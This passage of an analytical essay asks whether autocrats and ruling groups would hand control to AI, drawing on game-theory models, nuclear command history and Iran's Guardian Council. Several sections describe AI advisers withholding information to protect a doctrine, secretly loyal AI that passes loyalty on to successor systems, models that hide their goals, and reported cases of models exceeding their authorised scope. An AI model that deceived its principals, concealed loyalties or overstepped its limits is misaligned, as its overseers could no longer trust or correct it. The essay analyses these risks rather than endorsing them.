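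Harari's argument also depends on the AI having a reason to manipulate the ruler, which a truly obedient AI would not have. The danger would come from an AI that its makers had failed to make obedient, one that served somebody else, or one that put the doctrine first and noticed that the ruler was wavering. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's does better to withhold information while the boss can overrule him. This suggests that an AI adviser committed to the doctrine could protect it, even with no formal power, by never mentioning that a compromise was available.

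### Would rival advisers help?

Rulers have traditionally guarded against losing control by consulting several advisers who dislike each other. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a second adviser makes treason more expensive. Forethought similarly recommends that democratic governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

This helps more if the advisers fail independently. Suppose each misses or hides a real danger 20 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, two advisers will fail together only 4 percent of the time, and three less than 1 percent. But if half of each adviser's failures come from a blind spot they all share, two will fail together about 11 percent of the time and three about 10 percent. Adding more advisers cannot bring the figure below 10 percent.

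AI advisers could easily share a blind spot. Copies of one system have the same faults, and systems from different companies may have learned from much the same text. An autocrat would also have trouble finding independent suppliers. Suppliers in his own country all answer to his security services, which he may want to check, and foreign suppliers answer to other governments.

Two independent advisers might still read the same police files. Antonia's letter was useful to Tiberius because she knew things that Sejanus was keeping from him, whether or not she was cleverer than Sejanus. A ruler would probably gain more from a second source of facts than from a second machine to interpret them, so it might be worth keeping some human informants even if they are slower and less able than AI.

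A ruler with several AI advisers would also have to decide which to believe when they disagreed. If one reported that the army was plotting and another that the first had misread the evidence, a ruler who couldn't follow either analysis might just pick the one he found more agreeable. But he would at least know from the disagreement that something needed looking into, which he wouldn't learn from a single adviser.

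### What frightened people teach the machines

The ruler's repression can give all his advisers the same blind spot. People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so the more a government represses, the less its AI can learn from what they write. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*

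Yang tested this on censorship, as Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a Chinese company's model for judging how politically sensitive a post is. He found that AI censors were less accurate where there had already been more censorship. Their accuracy dropped further in a crisis, when people start saying things they had kept to themselves. Training on more posts of the same kind barely helped, but training on uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped significantly.

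A government can therefore make up for some of the speech it has silenced by using material from freer countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks this has limits, because people inside China often discuss politics in quite different language from people on Western platforms.

Yang studied systems that pick out forbidden posts, but an AI adviser that tried to measure public anger from what people write would have the same gap in its data, and it would be least reliable just before an uprising. Autocrats have long known about this problem. Farrell notes that they run opinion polls that only officials see and set up petition systems, so that they can learn what the public thinks without the public learning it too. One commenter on his post replies that the Chinese regime has survived since 1949 by relying on reports from local officials and informers, and may not need very good data. That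 is a fair point about survival, but a regime that gave up its informers because it trusted AI would be worse off than before.

Even with better data, a ruler would still have to choose between two kinds of error. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold. If it is low, the police harass many innocent people and make new enemies, while a high one makes them miss real plotters. A ruler who leaves the threshold to his engineers lets them decide how many innocent people the police will arrest, perhaps without realising that there was a choice to make.

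Human checking could catch some of the errors, but it takes away the speed that made the machine attractive. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments swing between being too strict and too lax. Their main example is China's pandemic controls, including the health codes. Protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing abruptly dropped many of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of automated control, and it was, but China's leaders could still reverse the policy within weeks. They had kept the officials and police they needed to run the country without the codes.

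### Loyalties nobody can see

A ruler could also lose control to AI with secret loyalties, a possibility Forethought considers. Such AI appears to serve its owner while working for somebody else. For example, the head of an AI company could have his AI workforce build a new generation of systems that were secretly loyal to him. Those systems could build the same loyalty into the next generation, and so on until some of them were running an army's robots, without any other human needing to know.

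Researchers have already built demonstration systems that hide their goals until they have a chance to act. Forethought expects careful testing before military use, but warns that secret loyalties may be very hard to detect, especially if the builders are technically far ahead of the inspectors. This would be a particular problem in an autocracy, where few people outside the government may examine its systems and the official in charge of inspections might be the one hiding a secret loyalty.

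An engineer who believed in the official ideology, and feared that the ruler would betray it, could build an AI system that was secretly loyal to the doctrine rather than to any person. The ruler would then have an autonomous ideological agent that he had never approved. It would follow his orders as long as they fit the doctrine, so he might not find out until he tried to change course. Forethought doesn't discuss this case, but the same reasoning applies, and this is probably the most direct way for a regime to end up with an AI that none of its leaders would have chosen. The engineer would need both the skill and the conviction to do it, and would have to work where nobody competent was checking.

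A machine can also exceed its orders without being loyal to anyone else. Two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had failures of this kind in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

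This evidence shows that skilled developers could not yet guarantee an obedient product, even though they had strong commercial reasons to sell one. It does not show that the systems wanted power or cared about any ideology. The developers were also testing for such problems, and Anthropic published what it found. But an engineer in a dictatorship who discovers that the leader's new AI disobeys orders may keep quiet for fear of being blamed.

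### The cautious ruler and the careless one

These dangers should matter most to a ruler where a disloyal machine could do him the most harm. Suppose, for illustration, that he gains 1 from automating the secret police if the system is loyal and loses 100 if it isn't, because he would be removed from office and perhaps killed. He gains on average only if the chance of disloyalty is below 1 in 101. If he also gains 1 from automating the schools but would lose only 5 if that system were disloyal, the chance need only be below 1 in 6. A cautious ruler might therefore automate much of his government but keep people in charge of his bodyguard, his communications and the off switch.

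Testing won't do much to reassure a ruler that his AI secret police are loyal. If a system passes 300 independent trials in a row, he can normally be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a hundred trials. But a disloyal system that is waiting for a coup would pass all 300, just as a loyal one would, so he couldn't tell them apart from the results.

A cautious ruler would also pay to keep the ability to take back what he had delegated to AI. He would employ officials who could run the ministries without it, and he would sometimes switch the AI systems off to make sure that they still could. This is expensive and brings no visible benefit in a good year, so it would be an obvious thing to cut when money was short. He would also have to accept slower decisions, which is harder in wartime.

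A careless ruler would dismiss those officials, take an AI system's years of good service as proof of its loyalty, and connect the police, the banks and the army to it because that was convenient. He might lose power without ever deciding to give it up, and his ministers might not notice when it happened. Harari worries that the choices of a few such dictators could have serious consequences for everyone, and other rulers' caution would not prevent this.

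Personalist dictators have the most to lose, but they may not be the most careful with AI. If Egorov and Sonin are right, fear has already led many of them to surround themselves with mediocre subordinates, who would be the least able to notice that an AI had stopped doing what the ruler wanted.

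## Whether rivalry between states forces delegation

The claim that rivalry will force governments to give up control to AI, whatever their rulers prefer, often mixes two separate arguments. The speed argument is that a state whose army waits for human approval makes decisions more slowly, and so will lose to a state whose army doesn't. The commitment argument is that a machine nobody can talk out of its goal can deter an enemy whom the ruler couldn't deter himself. Only the commitment argument gives a ruler a reason to build something he can't command.

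### Fighting at machine speed

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, predicted that algorithms would drive war to "machine speed". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, consider what this could mean for nuclear powers. Software might be better than a human pilot at spotting and avoiding air defences, for example, and many such small advantages could let a whole army move faster than its enemy. Some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", when fighting becomes too fast for human decisions.

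Suppose a battle requires 1,000 decisions an hour about what to shoot at, and an officer takes 30 seconds to approve each one. He would need more than eight hours to approve one hour of fighting, so an army that required his approval would probably lose. But the aim of the war needs reconsidering far less often. The ruler can spend an evening deciding to settle for half a province while his machines fight on under the morning's orders, and obeying his decision does not slow them down.

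In Ukraine, both sides have fitted some drones with software that steers them to the target after jamming cuts the operator's link. The software has to recognise a tank, and giving it an ideology to pursue would not help it do that.

Governments will also feel pressure to stop checking every decision about supplies and weapons research, and an official ideology can be a handicap in both. In 1949 Soviet officials planned a conference to condemn "idealism" in modern physics, as they had condemned genetics the year before, but they cancelled it. By one account, the physicist Igor Kurchatov had told Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the atomic project, that there would be no bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics.

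Rivalry also rewards rulers who can change sides. Ibn Saud needed an agreement with Britain, and Stalin thought he needed one with Hitler. An AI with the doctrine as its own goal might have resisted both agreements, so a ruler with dangerous neighbours has an extra reason to prefer an obedient AI.

Means and ends are sometimes hard to separate. Horowitz and his co-authors worry that an automated weapon might hit part of an enemy's local command network without recognising its link to the enemy's nuclear forces. The machine would only have been choosing a target, but it could start a nuclear war that the ruler who deployed it never wanted. The ruler could require his approval for certain targets, which would slow the weapon's response, or he could accept less control over how large the war becomes. Either way, an obedient machine would have no end of its own, and it would stop when he ordered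 a ceasefire.

Horowitz and colleagues also point out that automation that helps one side can harm both when both adopt it. A state that fears it will lose before it understands what is happening might put its nuclear weapons on higher alert, automate their launch or fire first. Some of these measures would make its threats harder to take back.

### Agents who won't back down

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why someone might want an agent whose preferences differ from his own. One of his examples is hiring thugs to collect extortion money. A gangster who threatens to burn down a shop may hesitate once the owner refuses to pay, because a burnt shop earns him nothing. If he sends a man who enjoys starting fires, the owner will probably pay. A government can do something similar by publicly giving command of a disputed border to a general known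 for ferocity.

John Vickers applied the idea to companies in 1985. In an invented example, two firms sell the same product, and each unit earns a profit of 12 minus the total number of units they make. If both firms aim only for profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one owner publicly hires a manager whose pay depends partly on sales, and the manager therefore makes 6 units, the other firm does best to cut back to 3. The rival then earns 9 and the first owner earns 18, which is more than he would earn if his manager aimed only for profit.

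But his rival can hire the same kind of manager. If both owners choose the best contract they can, each firm makes 4.8 units and earns about 11.5, less than it would earn if neither had delegated.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that the best kind of manager depends on how firms compete. When firms compete by choosing quantities, owners want managers who are more aggressive than the owners themselves. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, owners want less aggressive managers, because a manager who is reluctant to cut prices encourages the other firm to keep its prices up too. Rivalry between states might likewise favour a conciliatory agent in some disputes, such as an arms race in which each side would stop if the other did.

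They also found that owners who compete on quantity depart less from plain profit-seeking when they are unsure of their future costs. A ruler can seldom predict what a war will cost him in ten years, so he probably has even more reason than a company to be careful about fixing his agent's aims.

### The price of a needless war

Suppose a rival wants one of the ruler's provinces but would not fight a war for it. If the rival seizes it, the ruler loses 5 by conceding or 10 by fighting, so he would rather concede. The rival knows this and seizes the province.

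The ruler could instead hand the defence of the border to a machine that will fight whatever the losses. The rival then expects a war and stays away, so the ruler's payoff is 0. He does better because he has given up the choice not to fight, which he would have wanted if an invasion had begun.

But the machine might start a war nobody needed, for instance by mistaking a military exercise for an invasion. If the probability of this is *e*, the ruler's expected loss is 10*e*, compared with a certain loss of 5 if he keeps the decision himself. He gains from delegating only if

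10*e* < 5,

which means that *e* must be below 50 percent. If the war would be nuclear and cost 1,000, the condition becomes 1,000*e* < 5, and *e* must be below 0.5 percent.

That limit covers the machine's whole period of service, so over twenty years it allows about a 0.025 percent chance of a needless war each year, or one such war every 4,000 years. The limit is stricter if an invasion isn't certain. If the chance of an invasion were one in ten, the ruler would lose 0.5 on average by keeping the decision, so *e* would have to be below 5 percent for the ordinary war and 0.05 percent for the nuclear one.

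The commitment works only if the rival can see it and the ruler can't undo it. The table leaves out accidental wars.

| Who controls the border | What the rival does | What the ruler gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler | Seizes the province, expecting him to concede | −5 |
| A machine that the rival knows will fight | Stays away | 0 |
| The same machine, kept secret | Seizes the province and finds himself at war | −10 |
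| A machine that the rival knows the ruler can switch off | Seizes the province, expecting him to switch it off | −5 |

A ruler is worse off with a secret machine than with no machine. Companies face a similar problem when they delegate. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* drops the usual assumption that competitors can observe each other's agreements, and finds that delegating then gives a firm no strategic benefit unless it can prove that it has no hidden agreements. Such proof is virtually impossible, according to the paper.

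A ruler would have to prove that he had no hidden off switch, although he has good reason to want one. Horowitz and his co-authors note that software makes this hard to prove, because an enemy can't easily tell before a crisis what it will do. They compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window, but if he can't show that it's gone, he loses the ability to steer and gains nothing. A ruler could let foreign inspectors examine his machine, but they might learn how to defeat it.

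A commitment the ruler can't undo also makes a war harder to end. In 2018 Vladimir Putin confirmed that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, known as Status-6 or Poseidon. Horowitz and his co-authors calculate that the drone would take more than two days to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If Russia couldn't recall it, Russian diplomats would be trying to negotiate peace while the drone was still on its way.

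### A rule instead of a doctrine

A machine that guards a province needs only a narrow instruction, such as to fire if foreign troops cross the river. Giving it the whole official ideology would add reasons for war and so raise *e*. If the doctrine promises to liberate the workers of every country, the machine might attack neighbours who had left the province alone. Under human believers, most of the revolutions that Levitsky and Way studied led to war.

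A rival would also find it harder to work out from a doctrine which actions to avoid. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) offer some evidence in *Out of the Loop* that this matters. They asked people in Britain to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In their first survey, when the warning didn't mention nuclear weapons, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia would probably use one if NATO ignored the warning. The figure was 56 percent when Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike.

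A rival can sometimes evade a narrow rule. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with soldiers who wore no insignia, and a machine watching for Russian insignia would have missed them. The ruler might therefore prefer a machine with a broader goal, such as keeping the province by whatever means necessary. But he still wouldn't need to give it views on private trade or religion. A narrow rule may also deter actions it doesn't cover. Putin's explicit threat made people in the survey less willing to support even military action he hadn't mentioned.

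Schwartz and Horowitz mainly tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. They told some respondents that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others that Russia's AI would launch automatically as soon as its sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Among 800 members of the public in 2023, automation raised the average estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat from about 11 percent to 20 percent.

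The results were weaker in two later surveys, which left out the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Among about 1,060 members of the public, automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy Putin. The 117 members of parliament surveyed in October 2024 thought a nuclear strike was about equally likely with or without automation, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated.

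Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or may have thought voters would forgive them for backing down. Among the MPs, making the threat explicit increased opposition to defying it by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added another 0.18. A ruler can therefore get much of the benefit by making the threat explicit, without giving up control.

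The surveys may exaggerate what automation would achieve, because respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real enemy might doubt that it was. The surveys also measured how the target of a threat would react, and did not test whether a ruler would accept the risk of making one. Respondents in the first survey thought an accidental nuclear strike about 13 percentage points more likely under automation, and a ruler might well share that fear.

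### What Perimeter left to people

The closest real system to such a machine was the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Bruce Blair (1993) described a test on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. He wrote that the system would launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed or disabled the top commanders.

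Horowitz and his co-authors, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers, describe a system that left more to people. It was meant for a crisis, and somebody had to switch it on. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected an explosion, the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a fixed period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would give duty officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Those officers could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

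Several former officials say that Perimeter was in service, but they do not make clear how much of it was automatic. Others say the Soviet Union studied or developed a dead hand but never deployed it, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. According to the more detailed accounts, people would still have decided whether to switch it on and whether to launch. But RAND, an American research institute, treats a false signal from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war, because the system allows a launch without orders from national leaders at the time of the launch.

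The Soviet government didn't tell the United States about Perimeter, so the system could not have worked as a commitment. Former officers said its purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders, who might otherwise feel they had to use their missiles before losing them. Leaders who were confident that somebody would retaliate after their deaths could wait to see whether an ambiguous warning was real. Perimeter thus gave living leaders more time to choose, instead of removing their choices as a commitment is supposed to. It resembled a trusteeship with a single instruction, since it gained authority only once the leaders had stopped responding.

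Soviet experience also suggests how high *e* could be. On 26 September 1983 an early-warning system reported five American missiles and gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the chance of a real attack was about even. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. Chatham House examines this case and one from 1995, when Russian forces briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack and human judgement again mattered. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000 and a province as 5, a machine that acted on a single alarm like Petrov's would cancel the gains from 200 successful commitments.

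A dictatorship may also give its machines bad information. The KGB built a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to give it reports that matched what the leaders already believed, so its assessments made the leaders more afraid. VRYAN only gave advice, but a machine with authority to launch an attack could have acted on the same reports.

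### Rulers who distrust their officers

Horowitz and his co-authors briefly suggest that a nuclear-armed regime might automate its forces because it fears a coup by its own officers, since automation could let a few trusted people control the weapons. But they mainly predict that states will accept riskier automation when they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike, and a democracy could have such doubts too. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need a dead hand of its own.

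A ruler would want one kind of machine to protect himself from a coup and another to deter an enemy. To prevent a coup, he would remove his officers' ability to refuse an order but keep his own ability to cancel it. This would also help deter an enemy who had been counting on the officers to mutiny, but the enemy could still hope that the ruler would back down. To remove that hope, the ruler would have to give up his ability to cancel the order, and with it some of his protection against his officers.

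North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, passed in September 2022, puts them under Kim Jong Un's sole command. It also requires them to strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't mention a machine, and officers would probably carry out the strike under a plan prepared in advance. The rule is narrow and public, as deterrence requires, and it leaves Kim in control while he can still give orders.

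The airstrikes that killed Ali Khamenei gave other autocrats a reason to think about such rules. A ruler who expects a similar attack might well want a system that is certain to retaliate after his death. But the system's purpose would be revenge, which doesn't require any information about his doctrine.

Russia seems more willing than the United States to remove crews from nuclear weapons. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that his country could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s, while the American general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21, particularly on nuclear missions. However, Horowitz and his co-authors found no evidence that even Status-6, Russia's uncrewed nuclear torpedo, could choose its own target. Comparing two countries also can't show that autocracy is the cause, especially since Russia's weaker conventional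 forces could explain the difference.

Competition between militaries has so far led to demands for obedient AI. In his dispute with Anthropic, Pete Hegseth wanted an AI that would refuse fewer orders, and he didn't ask for one with its own convictions.

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as countries that have made policy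 commitments of this kind.

Xi probably gave up very little. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so it has less use than Russia for a machine that makes nuclear threats more frightening. The statement also doesn't specify which humans should be in control, and in China the final decision presumably belongs to Xi. It includes no means of verification, and it leaves both countries free to automate early warning, targeting and all of conventional war.

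## Whether a ruling group would bind its leader to doctrine

Few autocrats govern alone. AI that obeyed only the ruler would suit him best, but his colleagues have good reason to dislike it, because he could use robots in the army and police to arrest any of his ministers without anyone else's agreement. They might prefer AI that enforced the ruling party's rules, and perhaps its doctrine, on everyone, including him. A ruling group could therefore build something close to an autonomous ideological agent even if none of its members would have built one for himself.

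### Promises a ruler can break

A ruler can't win or keep power without help, so he promises rewards to his supporters. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asks why they should believe him. In his model, leaders fight over an island that yields steady revenue, and each recruits captains by promising them a share of the revenue. The winner needs his captains again whenever a new challenger arrives. Between battles he can govern without them, so he is tempted to keep the money.

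The number of captains a leader can recruit depends on what they could do if he cheated one of them. In Myerson's numerical example, the leader rules an island that yields 90 a year, and a challenger arrives about every five years.

| How the captains are organised | What happens if the ruler cheats one of them | Largest rival force against which he can still recruit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each deals with the ruler alone | That captain stops fighting for him | 12 captains |
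| They meet at court and compare notes | None of them fights in the next battle | 16 captains |
| They meet at court and can depose him | He loses power at once | 38 captains |

Leaders who can choose the size of their forces end up with 30 captains each, who cost the ruler 75 of his income of 90. Keeping his promise to pay them is worth 100 to him in total, with later years counting for less. If the only penalty for cheating were that nobody fought for him next time, he would do better to keep all 90 until the next challenger beat him, which is worth 360. If his court can depose him at once, cheating is worth nothing. A leader whose court can't depose him is therefore unable to recruit anybody.

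Suppose the ruler then acquires robots that obey only him and win every battle. He can keep all 90 every year, which is worth 1,800 at the same discount rate, and his colleagues can no longer remove him. They should expect this, so they should not believe him if he promises to keep paying them once he has the robots.

A leader can also free himself gradually. Svolik argues that allies who aren't sure a rebellion would succeed can't fully deter him from taking more power, and that several successful grabs may leave him too strong to stop. Suppose a minister would lose 10 on average by joining a plot, allowing for the chance that it fails and the leader has him shot. If the leader takes the border police away from him, a loss of 3, he will probably put up with it. Four such losses add up to 12, more than he would have expected to lose by joining a plot at the start, but by then a plot is less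 likely to work. An AI that simply enforced the rules would have no such reason to let the first breach pass.

Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model the threat of rebellion more closely. Each ally has a rough private idea of what a challenger is offering, and has to guess how many others will join. Let ρ be the share of allies that a rebellion needs, b what the ruler pays a loyal ally, and r the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails. On their assumptions, an ally rebels only if he thinks the challenger's offer is worth more than

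ρ × (b + r).

In an invented example, a rebellion needs half the allies to succeed, the ruler pays each ally 4 (b), and a failed rebel loses 6 (r). The offer then has to exceed 5 while the ruler pays his allies, but only 3 if he stops, so cheating them puts him in more danger. With an obedient AI police force, a rebellion might need nine allies in ten and a failed rebel might lose 60. The offer would then have to exceed 57.6 if the ruler paid and 54 if he didn't, so cheating his allies would hardly affect his safety.

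Boix and Svolik conclude that the committees through which allies monitor a ruler work only while the allies could credibly rebel. Rulers abandon such institutions when power shifts markedly in their favour. Myerson attributes the credibility of a rebellion mainly to the allies' shared expectations of each other, while Boix and Svolik stress facts such as how power is distributed. If Myerson is right, an AI could do a lot for a leader's colleagues just by telling all of them whenever he broke a rule, whereas on Boix and Svolik's account it would also need soldiers to help them that much.

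### A machine to enforce the bargain

Dictatorships lack a neutral judge partly because neither the ruler nor his allies want one. Boix and Svolik point out that an authority strong enough to enforce the bargain between ruler and allies would also limit the powers both want to monopolise.

Forethought's paper on lock-in suggests, speculatively, that AI could enforce a compromise between people or institutions that disagree seriously about values. The parties might agree on goals that represent all their interests, design AI systems that have those goals, and give those systems the military power to enforce the compromise later. This would solve the commitment problem, because nobody would have to trust anyone else's promises. The proposal mainly concerns cooperation between nations, but the reasoning should also apply to a party leadership whose members distrust each other.

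Suppose nine people run a party. They agree that the leader must retire at 70, that private firms may employ no more than a third of the workforce, and that nobody may arrest one of the nine unless six of them vote for it. They put the capital's guards under the command of an AI that enforces these terms. If the leader orders an arrest without that vote, the guards stay in their barracks. If six of the nine can also change the AI's instructions, the group can revoke the delegation, but the leader cannot do so alone. He would find the AI as hard to redirect as one that pursued the ideology autonomously, even though it still obeys the group.

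But this arrangement lets any six members rewrite the rules and purge the other three. To protect every member, the AI would have to refuse some orders from the majority too, and then even the whole group might be unable to correct the AI if they had made a mistake.

The ability to make binding commitments can also make conflict worse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that several parties could lock in incompatible demands. It concerns bargaining between powerful AIs, but two ministers could make the same mistake. The interior minister might build police robots that will never accept a reformer as leader, while the defence minister builds robot soldiers that will accept only a reformer.

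A simpler option is for each of the nine to control some of the robots. Anne Meng's *Accessing the state* argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they change the balance of power, for example by giving senior posts to people who can use them to build their own support. A defence minister with his own obedient robots would be a credible rival in this sense. The group would be sharing power in the traditional way, with the usual risk of a coup or civil war, and would not need to build doctrine into any of the robots.

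### Text, interpreter and amendments

A leadership that still wanted a shared AI guardian would first have to agree on what the AI should enforce. Most of the nine probably care more about avoiding arrest than about the official ideology, and the ideology gives them little protection. Stalin, for example, had other party leaders executed on charges of betraying the revolution. An AI that took communist doctrine literally might also conclude that several of the nine were violating it, because they had villas and sons in business. They would be safer if the AI enforced rules about votes, arrests and retirement instead.

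Doctrine could still get into the agreement. It is the one text that all nine have publicly sworn to uphold, so none of them can easily object to it. A faction that expected to lose influence might also insist on it. For example, if the older members feared that the younger ones would bring back private trade, they could demand a ban on it as a condition of accepting everything else. The group could then end up fixing an official ideology in place mostly because its members were worried about each other.

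The ruling group would also have to agree on how to interpret the doctrine. Politicians often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read in its own way. Forethought expects an AI guardian to ask its founders how their goals apply to many difficult cases, but answering could reopen disputes that the vague wording had settled. The guardian would also need a policy on changes that were coming but not yet official. For example, if everyone knew that next month's party congress would legalise private trade, the guardian would have to decide whether to close a shop today. A comment on the forum post *Law-Following AI 3* makes the same point about AI that has to obey the law, noting that American judges sometimes regard a precedent as bad law even though no higher court has overruled it.

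How long the doctrine lasts would depend mostly on the rule for amending it. If six of the nine members can amend it, a leader with four reliable followers needs only one more vote besides his own, and he may get it by filling the next vacancy. The agreement would therefore have to cover appointments too. If all nine must consent, one member can block any change for as long as he holds his seat. If nobody can amend it, the members remain bound by the doctrine even if they all change their minds.

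### Iran's guardians

Iran has had human guardians of doctrine since shortly after its 1979 revolution. Its Guardian Council has twelve members, according to Iran Front Page's *Iran's parliament elects three legal experts to Guardian Council*. The Supreme Leader appoints six Islamic jurists, and parliament approves six lawyers whom the judiciary nominates. The council can veto any bill it thinks conflicts with Islamic law or the constitution, and it decides who may run for president or parliament.

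The Guardian Council's vetoes soon became a problem for the government. According to IranWire, the council rejected bills on labour, urban land, foreign trade and mines. In 1981 the speaker of parliament asked the first Supreme Leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, to overrule it, and he let the disputed bill take effect temporarily. In 1984 Khomeini told the council to stand firm on Islamic principles without appearing to interfere in everything.

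The argument reached its peak over labour law, after Khomeini ruled that the state could impose conditions on employers who used its roads, ports and electricity. Iran Data Portal's *Admonition to Ayatollah Khamenei on the Limits of the Valiye Faqih's Authority* reproduces the exchange that followed. On 1 January 1988 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president, assured worshippers in a Friday sermon that any such conditions had to stay within accepted Islamic law. Five days later Khomeini publicly told him he was wrong.

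In his reply, *Letter to President Khamenei* (1988), which Iran Data Portal publishes in full, Khomeini wrote that government was one of the primary laws of Islam and took precedence over all the secondary ones, "even prayer and fasting and the hajj pilgrimage". He said the state could close mosques, suspend the pilgrimage and cancel its own religiously valid contracts with the people if the interests of the country and Islam required it. Otherwise, he argued, it would have no authority to conscript soldiers, collect customs duties or take private land for a road.

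On 3 February the heads of the three branches of government, the prime minister and Khomeini's son asked him to speed up the creation of a body to settle disputes between parliament and the Guardian Council (Malek-Ahmadi 2015, *Continuing Constitutional Crisis and Revision*). Three days later Khomeini set up the Expediency Council. It could pass a bill the Guardian Council had rejected if it judged that the state's interest required this. By November members of parliament were complaining that the Expediency Council had started making laws itself and that anyone could get a law passed by taking a proposal to it. Khomeini wrote back agreeing with them, blamed the needs of the war with Iraq, and promised to return to the constitution.

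The 1989 revision of Iran's constitution made the new Expediency Council permanent. According to WikiShia's *Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, it also called the Leader's authority "absolute" and dropped the requirement that he be a *marja*, one of the most senior clerics. Khamenei, who succeeded Khomeini that year, was the first to benefit, and he appointed the council's members from then on.

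Khomeini made an exception to the council's veto within about two years of the constitution's adoption, and after eight years he declared that the state could override religious law in general. Yet he kept the council, and it still has real power over legislation. Mehr News Agency reported in January 2026 that the council had sent a national plan for developing AI back to parliament, and reported that September that the council had approved a later version. Iran's rulers have tolerated the council for more than forty years, but they partly choose its members and can overrule its decisions.

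The Guardian Council has also been useful to Iran's Supreme Leaders, and has restrained their colleagues much more than it has restrained them. In 2013 it barred Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani from running for president, although he had already served two terms and was chairman of the Expediency Council.

Iran's speaker, president and prime minister did the most to weaken the Guardian Council. They asked Khomeini to overrule it because they had to run a country at war and it kept blocking their bills. In IranWire's view, he created the Expediency Council reluctantly. This is evidence against the idea that ruling groups want doctrine to protect them from their leader, since officials who wanted that should have defended the Guardian Council. Members of a ruling group are usually also ministers, and a strict guardian of doctrine would obstruct their work more often than their leader would try to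 purge them.

An AI guardian might have handled the dispute of January 1988 badly. Khamenei was a cleric who had worked with Khomeini for years, yet he misunderstood Khomeini's view on whether the state had to obey religious law. If an AI had questioned both men beforehand, it might have received opposite answers. If it had adopted Khamenei's reading, it would have treated Khomeini's letter as an order to break the doctrine, and Khomeini would have needed some way to force it to build the roads he wanted.

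Iran's present rulers are still loosening religious requirements. Since 1983 the intelligence minister has had to be a jurist qualified to issue his own religious rulings. In November 2026 parliament voted to accept a master's degree and relevant experience instead, according to Tehran Times' *Majlis approves reform of Intelligence Ministry structure*. The speaker said the reform began with an order from the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. A representative of the Leader would check that the ministry's internal rules complied with Islamic law. Tuổi Trẻ's *Lãnh đạo tối cao Iran ra chỉ thị cải tổ bộ máy* reports that the change follows years of intelligence failures, including the airstrikes that killed Mojtaba's father, and that the Guardian Council still has to approve it.

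### Two terms in Beijing

China's leaders tried to restrain each other with rules about tenure instead of doctrine. The 1982 constitution, adopted after Mao's death, limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Svolik adds that informal rules later set similar limits, along with retirement ages, for the party's leading bodies. He thinks this system restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because each was first among equals in a leadership split between two evenly balanced coalitions. It could not have restrained Mao and did not restrain Deng Xiaoping, who dominated Chinese politics without ever being president or head of the party.

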